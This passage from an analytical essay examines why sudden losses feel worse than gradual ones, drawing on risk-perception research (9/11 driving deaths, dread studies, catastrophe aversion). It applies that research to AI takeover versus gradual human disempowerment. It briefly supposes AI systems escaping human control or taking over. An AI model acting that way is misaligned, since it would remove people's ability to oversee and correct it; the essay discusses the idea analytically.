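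A single-incident clause also keeps the threshold useful for identifying the most dangerous models. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular AI systems, and any product used on that scale will eventually be involved in more than 50 serious injuries. If unrelated injuries were counted together, nearly every major model would pose a "catastrophic risk".

Other laws can deal with gradual harms. Saeri and colleagues assign the structural problems to competition policy, labor protections and similar arrangements rather than to developers' safety teams. A legislator could therefore think gradual disempowerment is worse than a cyberattack and still vote for SB 53. The narrow definitions become a problem if lawmakers treat them as a complete list of what could go badly wrong, or if no other law covers the rest.

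### Are experts freer of dread?

Slovic and his colleagues thought dread had little effect on experts' risk judgments, because in their early study the experts' ratings closely followed yearly deaths. Gene Rowe and George Wright (2001) challenged this view in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*. They reviewed the nine empirical studies then available and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately.

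Rowe and Wright found methodological weaknesses in the early research. Slovic's team had only 15 experts, who rated 30 hazards ranging from power mowers to nuclear power, and nobody specializes in all of them. In later studies, experts and laypeople also differed in social and demographic characteristics that are related to risk judgments. If the expert group contains more men, for example, and men tend to give lower risk ratings, the experts may seem calmer for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. The review shows that the studies could not establish the difference many people had inferred from them, but it does not show that experts feel as much dread as everyone else.

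AI experts also lack the kind of death statistics that made the experts in the early study look detached. No such statistics exist for a loss of control over AI, so experts have to rely more on imagination and judgment, which leaves more room for dread to influence them. Saeri and colleagues found the sharpest disagreement over how likely catastrophe is, especially for risks without historical precedents.

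The Delphi experts may also have been unusually worried. They were specialists in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and they rated only the risks in their own areas. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, did. This gap could mean that the experts know more about the danger, or that people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. The Delphi study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it did not measure dread. Researchers could test the role of dread directly by asking the same experts to rate each risk for dread and speed as well as severity, then checking whether dread predicts severity ratings among risks with similar expected losses.

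### Does attention to crises cause disempowerment?

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that misjudging gradual harms also helps to cause one of them, humans' gradual loss of influence. "Policy myopia" is the tendency of governments to respond to visible crises and neglect less visible structural risks. Sahoo considers it the primary way this loss would happen once artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, helps to govern.

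The argument has three steps. First, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make dramatic, short-term problems seem most urgent. Officials have to respond quickly, human deliberation starts to seem too slow, and institutions hand more decisions to AI. Second, repeated emergencies use up the money and staff needed for long-term work, and experts in prevention leave. Institutions eventually lack the skills to challenge the AI's recommendations. Third, the values built into the AI systems stay fixed as people's values change. Nobody can revise the systems' values any longer, and elections still take place but decide little.

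Parts of this are plausible, since emergencies compete with prevention for money and people can lose skills they stop using. But Kulveit and colleagues explain disempowerment through competition alone, and competition could have this effect even if policymakers paid close attention to long-term risks. Sahoo would therefore need to show that myopia contributes a great deal beyond competition before calling it the primary mechanism.

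Sahoo supports the argument with a mathematical model. With its standard values, the central equation is:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

Here "capacity" is human institutions' ability to challenge AI decisions, and D is the share of decisions delegated to AI. U is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. If institutions delegate everything and stop using their own judgment, they lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year, and more than half of their initial capacity within four years. In a second equation, delegation increases as dramatic events become more prominent and as human capacity declines.

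In the simulations, capacity falls below a point of no return after 15–20 years, or after 8–50 years if the rate of decay is varied. Sahoo takes the consistent outcome as a sign of robustness. But the equation doesn't allow capacity to grow, for instance through training or hiring. If institutions delegate even a tenth of their decisions, capacity shrinks every year however well they use the rest. Sahoo therefore assumes the irreversible decline that the model is supposed to demonstrate, and also assumes, without testing it, that attention to dramatic events increases delegation.

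The evidence for the rates of decay is uneven. One of the works Sahoo cites as evidence that unused skills fade is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, and short-term memory is in any case very different from professional expertise.

Sahoo's historical evidence comes from the US federal budget. By Sahoo's classification, yearly spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and never recovered after the financial crisis. Sahoo says this spending fell from about 86% to 52% of total federal spending. These percentages cannot be right, because the federal government spent roughly $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is only about 6% of that. They may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined.

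Even if the percentages were correct, the budget figures would not establish the main claim. A lasting fall in prevention spending fits Sahoo's account, but it could also have come from changes in party control, deficit limits or the way Sahoo sorted the programs. The case study does not measure public attention or involve delegation to AI. Sahoo acknowledges that the study covers only one country and one period, and that the model takes the prominence of dramatic events as given, although political actors may create outrage on purpose.

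The causal claim is therefore a hypothesis, with a proposed mechanism but little evidence so far. Sahoo suggests measuring the decline by, for example, how long policy experts stay in prevention jobs and how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations. If Sahoo is right, officials should challenge recommendations less often after a run of highly publicized crises, and the drop should be larger in agencies that had to respond to the crises than in similar agencies that did not.

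## Why can the same loss feel worse when it comes all at once?

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could make a sudden loss feel worse than an equal gradual one. Some would make sudden losses more frightening, while others would make gradual losses easier to miss. Most studies measure fear or avoidance rather than perceived severity, and very few compare sudden and gradual versions of the same loss.

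### Driving instead of flying

On 11 September 2001, terrorists crashed four hijacked airliners in the United States, killing some 3,000 people. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) argued that the attacks also killed people indirectly. His hypothesis was that Americans flew less, some of them drove instead, and some of those drivers died in crashes. He contrasted "dread risks", his term for events that kill many people at once, with preventable medical errors, which killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. Few people would avoid a hospital even after learning about these errors.

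Airline passengers traveled 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12% fewer in December. Nobody recorded how many people drove instead, so Gigerenzer looked at total driving. Americans drove 0.9% more than a year earlier in the eight months before the September 11 attacks, and 2.8% more in the last three months of 2001. On rural interstate highways, where much long-distance driving takes place, the increase went from 1% to 5.2%.

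To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000. He raised this baseline by nine a month, because 2001 had been slightly above the average even before the attacks. For the next 12 months, the actual number was higher every month. The surplus was 317 crashes in the last three months of 2001 and 1,188 in the first nine months of 2002. There were 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, so:

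(317 + 1,188) × 1.06 ≈ 1,595 deaths

This is about six times the 256 people who died on the four planes. Gigerenzer stresses that the figure is an estimate, since data like these cannot rule out every other explanation.

Other researchers have doubted that people switching to cars caused the increase in traffic deaths after the attacks. A team led by J. C. Su found that deaths rose only in the Northeast, the region closest to the attack on New York. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, this pattern suggests that stress made people drive worse. Su's team also noted that driving in the US normally grew by about 2.9% a year, so the growth after the attacks was not unusual.

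The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) reports 1,018 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001, far more than the 336 or so that Gigerenzer's figures imply. The gap shows how much the estimate depends on the baseline, since the Michigan researchers projected from trends in 2000 and 2001 instead of using a five-year average. They also found that 45% of the extra deaths happened on local roads. Driving on rural interstates was 4% higher than expected, but deaths there were only 1% higher.

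Gigerenzer and a colleague later answered Su's team with data from every state, which *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) summarizes. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving per inhabitant was 27.2 miles higher than a year earlier, compared with an average yearly rise of 9.9 miles in the previous five years. Driving rose most in states with many highway miles or many cars per person, and closeness to New York mattered less. Deaths rose where driving rose, and were not related to closeness to New York. Fear alone was therefore a poor predictor of where people would die, because people also needed roads and cars to act on it.

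A year after the attacks, people were still driving about 3.5% more than two years earlier, compared with the 1.8% expected from the growth rate before the attacks. Gigerenzer writes that driving had returned to normal by then, when growth fell to 0.5%, but that growth was on top of the previous winter's raised level. Fatal crashes did return to their baseline, which suggests that something besides the extra miles, such as stress, contributed to the deaths.

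Attacks in Europe had different side effects. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards travelled less by train for two months but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise. In London, bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people in July 2005. Ayton and colleagues compared travel over roughly the next eight months with the trend from other years. Londoners made 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected, and the number of cyclists on major roads was 10.6% higher than expected. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists than expected were injured or killed, an increase of 15.4%, while car casualties did not rise.

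In all three countries people avoided the kind of transport that terrorists had attacked. By analogy, a sudden AI disaster that most people survived might lead them to avoid the type of system involved, at least where they had an alternative. With gradual disempowerment, there would be no such event to react to. But the travel data don't show that people thought 3,000 sudden deaths were worse than 3,000 slow ones, since someone may refuse to fly simply because another attack seems likely.

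### The size of a social circle

Fear of sudden deaths does not keep growing with the number of deaths. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, propose that people most fear events that could kill about as many people as they know well, roughly 100. To test this, they told participants that a disease, an earthquake or poisonous fumes from a factory would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people within a week, usually in the participant's own town. Each participant saw one number and rated, from 0 to 10, how afraid they would be. The table shows five of the seven experiments of this kind.

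| Participants | Threat | Change in fear from 10 to 100 deaths | Change in fear from 100 to 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 students in Spain | Disease | +1.4 | −0.04 |
| 30 Americans online | Poisonous fumes | +1.6 | +0.13 |
| 138 students in Spain | Disease | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| About 85 German internet users | Disease | +1.8 | +0.15 |
| 90 students in Germany | Disease in Germany | +1.4 | −0.3 |

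Some of these samples are tiny, with about ten people per group in the experiment on fumes, so no single result proves that fear stops rising. But the pattern is consistent. In the experiment with 138 students, the 95% confidence interval for the change in fear between 100 and 1,000 deaths runs from about −0.9 to +0.3, so fear might rise a little over that range, but much less than it does between 10 and 100. Participants also had room to give higher ratings, because average fear of 100 deaths was never above 8.

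In two further experiments, 178 Americans in total said how many deaths it would take for them to feel each of five levels of fear. The median answer for the highest level was 100 in both experiments. In one of them, participants also counted the people they regularly dealt with or cared about, and the median was 77.

The researchers checked whether 100 and 1,000 simply feel alike, and found that participants rated 1,000 as clearly larger and would be more upset to lose 1,000 euros than 100. In the last experiment, the 90 German students also rated a disease that would kill people in Egypt. Their fear was lower and did not depend on the number of deaths, so the effect seems limited to a person's own community.

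Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest an evolutionary origin. For most of human history people lived in small bands, and someone who lost the whole band might not have survived alone. But the details fit this explanation only loosely. People with larger social circles did not reliably name larger numbers of deaths (the correlation was 0.11), and the size of a participant's town made no significant difference. If 100 people died in a city of a million, most residents would lose no one from their circle. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suspect that people respond more to a general sense of how large a social circle is than to the thought of losing their own.

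These experiments show that the size of a sudden loss matters little beyond a certain point. Because every death in them came within a week, they don't show that a slower loss would be less frightening. A simple test would compare 100 deaths in a week with 100 deaths over ten years.

McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, offer a more exact evolutionary argument, based on a mathematical model. Suppose that a catastrophe hits a family line in one generation out of two and kills 60% of its members. Ignoring births, 100 relatives become 40 after two generations. If the relatives instead died independently, with the same average risk of 30% per generation, 49 would be left. Natural selection should therefore favor people who treat shared risks as larger than they are. If *p* is the share of relatives that a catastrophe kills, the model inflates the risk by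 a factor of

α = −ln(1 − p) / p

which is about 1.5 when *p* is 0.6. The effect depends on relatives living through the same dangers. It would have been weaker if early humans often moved between groups that faced different ones. The model also shows only that such a fear could have evolved, not that it did.

### Feeling, recall and neglected probabilities

McNamara and colleagues also note that people generally judge danger by feeling rather than by calculating the chance of death. The economists Gary Becker and Yona Rubinstein similarly argue that fear, rather than the risk of physical harm, drives people's response to terrorism, according to CAUSEweb's *How people respond to terrorist attacks*. Miles flown on US domestic airlines fell by 30% between August and October 2001. Part of that fall was probably seasonal, since Gigerenzer found a 20% fall when he compared October with the previous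 October. But two years after the September 11 attacks, air travel had still not regained its peak.

Fear also depends on the source of a disaster. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) describes simulations by William Burns and Paul Slovic of how fear spreads through a community. Using survey data, they predicted much more fear after a terrorist attack than after a technological accident or natural disaster, and found that fear can rise quickly but fades slowly. If hostile intent causes the extra fear, an AI takeover would frighten people partly because the AI systems mean to do harm. Gradual disempowerment involves no enemy, so speed alone would not explain a difference in fear between the two.

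In a 2003 article on terrorism, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related tendency that he called *probability neglect*. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and pay little attention to how unlikely it is. Someone who neglected probability completely would give the same weight to a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster as to a one-in-a-thousand chance, although the second counts a thousand times more in an expected-utility calculation.

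Many people avoided flying after the September 11 attacks, although according to Gigerenzer, driving 12 miles is about as likely to kill someone as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. This may be a sign of probability neglect, but it isn't clear proof, because many travelers did not know the figures and some may have thought that hijackings had become much more common.

In the flood insurance experiments, by contrast, people tended to refuse insurance against unlikely large losses. Perhaps this is because a laboratory flood is abstract, whereas millions of people had watched the World Trade Center towers fall. If so, people might dismiss an AI takeover for years and then, after one vivid incident, fear it with little regard to its probability. Fear of slow economic harm would change less because each step is undramatic.

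People may also judge how common a danger is by how easily they can recall examples. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, list this among the explanations for the fear of mass-loss events. People draw examples from the news and from people they know, so they may overestimate rare but dramatic dangers and underestimate common ones. Studies find that people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, but Bodemer and colleagues caution that some of this is a statistical effect, because random errors tend to pull guesses toward the middle.

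People may find the slow harms of AI easier to recall than the sudden ones, because they can remember deepfakes and layoffs but no AI takeover. This would fit the Clearer Thinking survey, in which the slow harms ranked higher. However, recall affects how likely a danger seems, and may not affect how severe people think it would be.

### Shifting baselines

A gradual loss can also seem smaller because people forget what they had. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baselines" in 1995, when he described how fisheries biologists judged changes in the abundance of fish. He explains in The Solutions Journal that each generation treats the world it first encounters as its standard and usually ignores earlier generations' standards. He thinks this may have helped people accept losses such as the decline of wildlife.

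If a fish population shrinks by 2% a year, it loses about 40% in 25 years and 78% in 75 years. Three successive generations of biologists, each working for 25 years, would each see a 40% decline, and none would know about the 78% loss unless they consulted old records. If the whole loss happened in one year, everyone working at the time would know its full size.

Epistemic erosion could follow this pattern. People who grew up with fabricated videos might think it normal that no recording proves anything, and would not miss a trust they never had. People could lose political influence in the same way if each generation handed a few more decisions to AI. But generations take decades to replace one another. If disempowerment took only ten or twenty years, as Critch's dates suggest, most adults would remember how things had been. They would overlook the loss only if they got used to it within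 their own lives, as people may do with changed weather.

Shifting baselines can eventually hide a sudden loss too. Children born after an abrupt takeover that left people alive would have no memory of human government. Under this mechanism, a sudden loss should therefore seem much worse than a gradual one at first, but the difference should shrink as the people who remember die.

### Misconduct in small steps

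In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) ran a set of experiments to test whether people accept others' cheating more readily when it grows slowly. The main result has since failed to replicate, so the experiments are no longer good evidence that people get used to gradual decline within minutes.

In the first study, 76 people looked at photographs of jars that held about $10 in pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of the amount, which participants had to approve or reject. To approve it, they signed a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10% of the truth. They received 4% of every estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid more, but there was a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 fine if they had approved an estimate that was too far off.

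For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. From round 11 onward, both groups saw identical estimates. Participants in the gradual group approved 52% of these, compared with 24% in the abrupt group.

In a second study, 74 people went through 12 similar rounds and then guessed the amounts themselves. Those who had seen a gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. The gradual group's sense of a normal jar seemed to have shifted, though not all the way to $14.

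Bazerman no longer stands by these claims. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, he wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original results. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

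Research on people's own cheating does not settle the matter, because the results conflict and because giving in to temptation is different from noticing what others do. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people whose opportunities to cheat grew in small steps cheated at twice the rate of other groups. But Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, reports four experiments that contradict the idea of a gradual slide into corruption.

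If the effect were real, regulators and voters would tolerate AI companies' rule-breaking, or AI systems' authority, more easily when either increased in small steps. This is plausible, but the support for it so far comes more from analogy than from experiments.

### Where the predictions conflict

If fear levels off near 100 deaths, a cyberattack that killed 100 people in someone's town would frighten that person as much as an AI takeover that killed everyone. Nobody has tested this, because the experiments stopped at 1,000 deaths. But the voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues rated existential risks as considerably more severe than other AI risks. Either fear rises again when all of humanity is at stake, or people judge severity by something other than fear.

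The model by McNamara and colleagues has different implications because its inflation factor depends on the share of relatives who die, not the number. The factor is 1.4 when half of them die, 2.6 at 90% and 4.7 at 99%, and grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. By this logic, 100 deaths should be far more frightening in a village than in a city. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero found no such difference, although their samples were too small to rule one out.

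The mechanisms also have different implications for a takeover in which nobody dies. Fear of losing one's social circle would not apply. Shifting baselines would still make a loss of control in one week more noticeable than the same loss over 30 years, but only if people knew about it. In AI 2027, most people don't notice that humans have lost control, so even a sudden loss cannot frighten them.

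Imagining a gradual loss is different from living through one. Someone who reads a description of human influence disappearing between 2040 and 2070 sees the beginning and the end within a minute, so their sense of what is normal has no time to shift. Surveys may therefore underestimate how differently people would react to sudden and gradual losses in real life. An experiment could partly correct for this by having one group read about the same 30 years in short yearly reports and rate the situation after each. If people adjust to each year's conditions, this group should rate the situation in 2070 as less bad than a group that reads only about 2040 and 2070.

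## Is it a mistake to count a sudden loss as worse?

If two catastrophes do the same harm, speed alone gives little reason to count the sudden one as worse. Most of the arguments researchers have offered for counting it as worse depend on something that often comes with speed, such as an earlier date, a danger that everyone shares, or bad news about the future. These differences can matter a great deal, so people who fear sudden catastrophes more are not necessarily mistaken.

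### Sudden deaths and early deaths

Bodemer and colleagues argue that it is "ecologically rational" to fear mass-loss events more than continuous risks, meaning that the fear suits the world people live in. They say a mass-loss event reduces a population more over time than a continuous risk that kills the same number of people. They measure the loss in person-years, counting the years the victims would have lived and the years of any children they would have had.

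Their simplest example is an imaginary population of ten children, ten young adults, ten older adults and ten elderly people. In each period everyone moves up one age group, the elderly die and every young adult has one child, so the population stays at 40. Then either a mass-loss event kills five young adults in period 1, or a continuous risk kills one young adult in each of periods 1 to 5. The table shows the population in both cases. The last column, which is not in the original example, shows the population if the mass-loss event happens in period 3 instead.

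| Period | One death in each of periods 1–5 | Five deaths in period 1 | Five deaths in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 35 | 40 |
| 2 | 37 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| 4 | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total loss | 35 | 55 | 35 |

The mass-loss event in period 1 causes the loss of 20 more person-periods than the continuous risk. Bodemer and colleagues call the unit "people-years", but people move up a 20-year age group each period, so "person-periods" is more accurate.

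The whole difference comes from timing. Each death lowers the population by one at first and by two from then on, because two members of the victim's family line would have been alive at any later time. Spreading the deaths out delays them by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 periods, or 10 periods in total. At two people per period, the difference is 20.

If the mass-loss event comes in period 3, the average date of the spread-out deaths, there is no difference. If it comes in period 5, the continuous risk is worse by 20. If it is equally likely to come in any of the five periods, the expected losses are the same. The sudden loss in the example therefore counts as worse because it comes early, not because it is sudden.

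Losing control earlier is still worse, so a fair comparison has to place the sudden loss halfway through the gradual one.

Bodemer and colleagues also ran three sets of more realistic simulations, and in all of them the continuous deaths came later on average because the two hazards began at the same time. In the first set, which used a population of 160, either half of one age group died at once or the same number of people died over ten years. The second set did the same with 20% of an age group in a model of the US population in 2010. In both sets, the hazards began at the start of the simulation. The third set used a population of 100 and did not distinguish age groups. Its starting date varied, but the two hazards still began together.

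The detailed results also fit an explanation based on timing. In the third set, the mass-loss event caused the loss of 906 more person-years than the continuous risk in a growing population, but only 137 more in a shrinking one. An early death removes more person-years in a growing population because the victim would have had more descendants. When the hazards killed older people in the population of 160, the gap shrank over the years and sometimes reversed. The death of someone past childbearing age removes only that person's remaining years, so delaying it mostly moves the loss to a later date.

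McNamara and colleagues object that the size of the effect depends on how many periods one counts. In the 40-person example, the sudden loss is 57% larger after six periods (55 against 35), but only 2% larger after 100 (995 against 975).

### Shared risks

McNamara and colleagues agree that evolution could make some causes of death count for more than others. But natural selection acts on genes, so they think the relevant group is the people who carry a particular gene, not the whole population. They also criticize Bodemer and colleagues for ignoring how often a catastrophe happens and that it threatens many carriers together.

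Their own inflation factor comes from the long-run growth of such a gene. Let *p* be the share of carriers that a catastrophe kills, *N* the number of carriers, *R* their birth rate and *M* their death rate from dangers that strike individuals independently. Between catastrophes, ln *N* grows by *R* − *M* a year. A catastrophe multiplies *N* by 1 − *p*, which adds the negative number ln(1 − *p*) to ln *N*. If catastrophes happen λ times a year on average, the long-run growth rate is

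r = R − M + λ ln(1 − p)

The average death rate from catastrophes is *C* = λ*p*. Substituting *C*/*p* for λ gives

r = R − (M + αC), where α = −ln(1 − p)/p

Deaths from catastrophes therefore slow the gene's spread α times as much as deaths from independent dangers at the same average rate. α is 1.05 when a catastrophe kills 10% of carriers, 1.53 at 60% and 2.56 at 90%. A catastrophe that kills 60% of carriers every 20 years kills an average of 3% a year, but slows the gene's spread as much as independent deaths at 4.6% a year. α has no upper limit because a catastrophe that kills every carrier eliminates the gene, however widely it had spread.

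The same mathematics applies to gambling. Suppose a bet is equally likely to double a gambler's money or lose 60% of it. The average result is a 20% gain. But a gambler who stakes everything each time is left with 80% of the original money after one win and one loss. The Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's wealth to stake, avoids this by maximizing long-run growth instead of the average result.

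The factor is close to 1 for most modern disasters. The September 11 attacks killed about one in 100,000 Americans, so if a gene's carriers were spread evenly over the country, the factor would be about 1.000005. McNamara and colleagues write that switching from flying to driving makes no evolutionary sense unless someone is traveling with a substantial share of their close relatives, and that other travelers should choose the safer option.

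The model also depends on whether deaths are shared, not on how suddenly they happen. A storm that kills 60% of carriers in one night and a drought that kills 60% of them over ten years both multiply their number by 0.4, so they lower ln *N* equally. If gradual disempowerment ended in human extinction, its inflation factor would be unlimited, like that of an abrupt takeover. Smoking also kills slowly, but the model treats it differently because it kills people independently of one another.

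Even a tendency that natural selection favored need not be a good guide to what people should value. McNamara and colleagues illustrate their theory with a choice between cars, which crash independently, and a plane, whose crash kills every carrier who flies that day. Suppose that a car trip kills 10 travelers in a million and that the plane crashes once in a million trips. According to the model, the most successful gene makes its carriers fly 90% of the time. Their average risk of death is then

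0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 per million trips

If all the travelers flew, the death rate would be 1 per million. Selection therefore favors behavior that nearly doubles the number of deaths, because that behavior keeps a single crash from wiping out the gene. Someone who cares about the travelers rather than the gene should want everyone to fly.

There are other reasons to think the death of a whole group is especially bad. Human extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, which many people think makes it much worse than the deaths alone. But this moral argument does not depend on what helped genes spread, and it applies to slow extinction too.

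### Accidents as signals

A sudden failure can also matter because of what people learn from it. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody, but according to Slovic, quoted in Sunstein's *The Laws of Fear* (2001), it led to stricter regulation, more public opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. *The Social Amplification of Risk*, by Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), proposes a framework to explain why events that experts consider minor can have large social and economic effects.

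Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff proposed one explanation in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), which is that accidents are signals of future trouble. A simple calculation shows how strong such a signal can be. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new technology is badly designed. If it is, it has a 20% chance of a serious accident each year, and if not, a 1% chance. When an accident happens, the probability of a bad design becomes

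(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.69

and the expected chance of an accident in the following year rises from about 3% to 14%. People would be right to become much more worried, even if the accident hurt nobody. One more car crash would have little effect on their expectations, because everyone already knows roughly how many crashes happen in a year.

How much a loss reveals about a risk depends on what people already know, as well as on how suddenly it happens. A steady rise in deaths from a new drug could reveal a serious defect just as an explosion could. Sudden failures are easier to notice and to connect with a cause, but people who overestimate how much one accident reveals may abandon a technology that is safer than its alternatives.

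The signal is a reason to expect more harm later and to do something about it, but it doesn't make the accident itself more severe. So a small incident in which an AI system escaped human control might deserve far more attention than the damage alone would justify. The argument doesn't apply to a takeover that kills everyone within hours, since nobody would be left to learn from it.

Public reactions to a disaster can do additional harm, as the extra road deaths after September 11 may show. In *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980), Keeney proposed valuing the direct personal impact of deaths separately from their indirect impact on society. A government that expects panic after a disaster has a reason to count the harm the panic would do. But this harm occurs only because people react strongly to sudden losses, so it can't justify that reaction.

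### Are catastrophes worse than the sum of their deaths?

Risk analysts have long debated whether one accident that kills many people is worse than many accidents that kill one person each. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff report that most proposals assumed the societal impact of an accident with *N* deaths depends on *N* raised to some power *k*. Many held that *k* should be above 1, which makes one large accident worse than many small ones. The three found too little justification for using any formula based only on the number of deaths, partly because it would leave out what an accident signals.

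Such a formula is also hard to apply to slow harms, because they don't consist of separate accidents. Suppose that *k* is 1.2 and that 3 million people die either in one day or at a steady rate over 30 years. If an analyst treats each year's deaths as one accident, the sudden loss counts as 30^0.2 times as bad, or about twice as bad. If the analyst treats all 30 years of deaths as one accident, the two losses count as equally bad. The formula gives no reason to prefer either period.

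In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), the economists Rheinberger and Treich use a broader definition. They call people *catastrophe averse* if, among risks with the same expected number of deaths, they prefer the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. This definition concerns uncertainty about how many people die, not how quickly they die. If 3 million people are certain to die either way, catastrophe aversion gives no reason to prefer that they die over 30 years rather than in one day.

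An example with two people and a single coin toss, adapted from one that Rheinberger and Treich discuss, shows what else can matter. The expected number of deaths is one in each situation.

| Situation | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die |
| Coin chooses | Only Ann lives | Only Ben lives |
| Fixed victim | Only Ann lives | Only Ann lives |

A catastrophe-averse person likes the shared fate least, because it is the only situation in which both people might die. Someone who wants people to have equal chances objects to the fixed victim. Someone who wants people to end up equal prefers the shared fate, because neither person does better than the other. A utilitarian who adds up people's welfare is indifferent among all three.

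Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for balancing individual risks conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss their own coin and die if it lands tails. This is fairer than killing Ben for certain, because their chances of dying are equal, but it creates a one-in-four chance that both die. Anyone who prefers the coin tosses because they are fairer accepts a more catastrophic risk.

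This proof assumes that people's risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that this assumption limits the proof's relevance to real catastrophes. If one coin flip decides whether Ann or Ben dies, they have equal chances and cannot both die, so the conflict disappears. But few large disasters work like this. An earthquake or an AI takeover usually makes people more likely to die together.

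### What people prefer in surveys

Surveys mostly do not find catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results on life-and-death choices that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show the opposite preference, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In one study, 222 people judged whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were. The study comes close to directly comparing concentrated and spread-out harm, and its result contradicts the idea that people always find a loss worse when it comes all at once.

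One possible reason is that repeated accidents suggest negligence. In another study, participants said the authorities should be held accountable for many small accidents but regarded rare large ones as random. These people may see a series of small accidents as a stronger sign that something is wrong than a single large one.

The results also depend on the hazard and the wording. A survey about nuclear and fossil-fuel power found catastrophe aversion, while one about road accidents found the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich connect this difference to dread and lack of control. In a 1982 note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott reported that most people would rather accept the certain loss of one unidentified person in a group than expose everyone to a small independent risk. Of the 118 participants, 100 chose the certain loss when the groups had 100 people.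 But when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 participants chose the independent risks.

Most of these studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they provide little evidence about the end of civilization. They also don't show that the majority is right. People may give large accidents too little weight because they can't feel the difference between 1,000 deaths and 10,000, which psychologists call *psychophysical numbing*. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that it is unclear whether people are catastrophe averse and whether they should be.

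Sunstein has argued for giving some catastrophes extra weight. In a 2007 example quoted by Rheinberger and Treich, a government can eliminate one of three problems: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, a 50% chance that 400 die, or the certain death of 200. Each has an expected death toll of 200. At about $8 million per life, the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at the time, standard cost-benefit analysis values eliminating any one of them at $1.6 billion. Sunstein would eliminate the risk to 200 million people first, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

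This is plausible because losses on that scale can destroy what survivors depend on, including courts, insurers and governments. Speed matters too. A hospital that can treat 100 patients a day could save 3,000 patients who arrive over a month, but not if they all arrive on the same morning. But the sudden disaster is worse in this case because more people die. If the 3,000 patients were certain to die either way, the hospital's limited capacity would not be a reason to call the sudden disaster worse.

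Concentrating harm can even reduce the total. Rheinberger and Treich cite an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four chooses among four planes, knowing that one is defective but not which. Each person's chance of dying is the same whether the family splits up or flies together. But if they fly together, there is almost no chance that some of them will survive to grieve for the others. Nobody would conclude from this that human extinction is better because it leaves no mourners.

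### Values or errors?

Slovic and Sunstein disagree about how much respect lay judgments of risk deserve. Slovic thinks laypeople have a "rival rationality", in which they consider factors that experts often leave out, such as whether a risk is involuntary or unfairly distributed. In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein accepts that these factors matter to people but argues that many disagreements between the public and experts come from simple factual mistakes.

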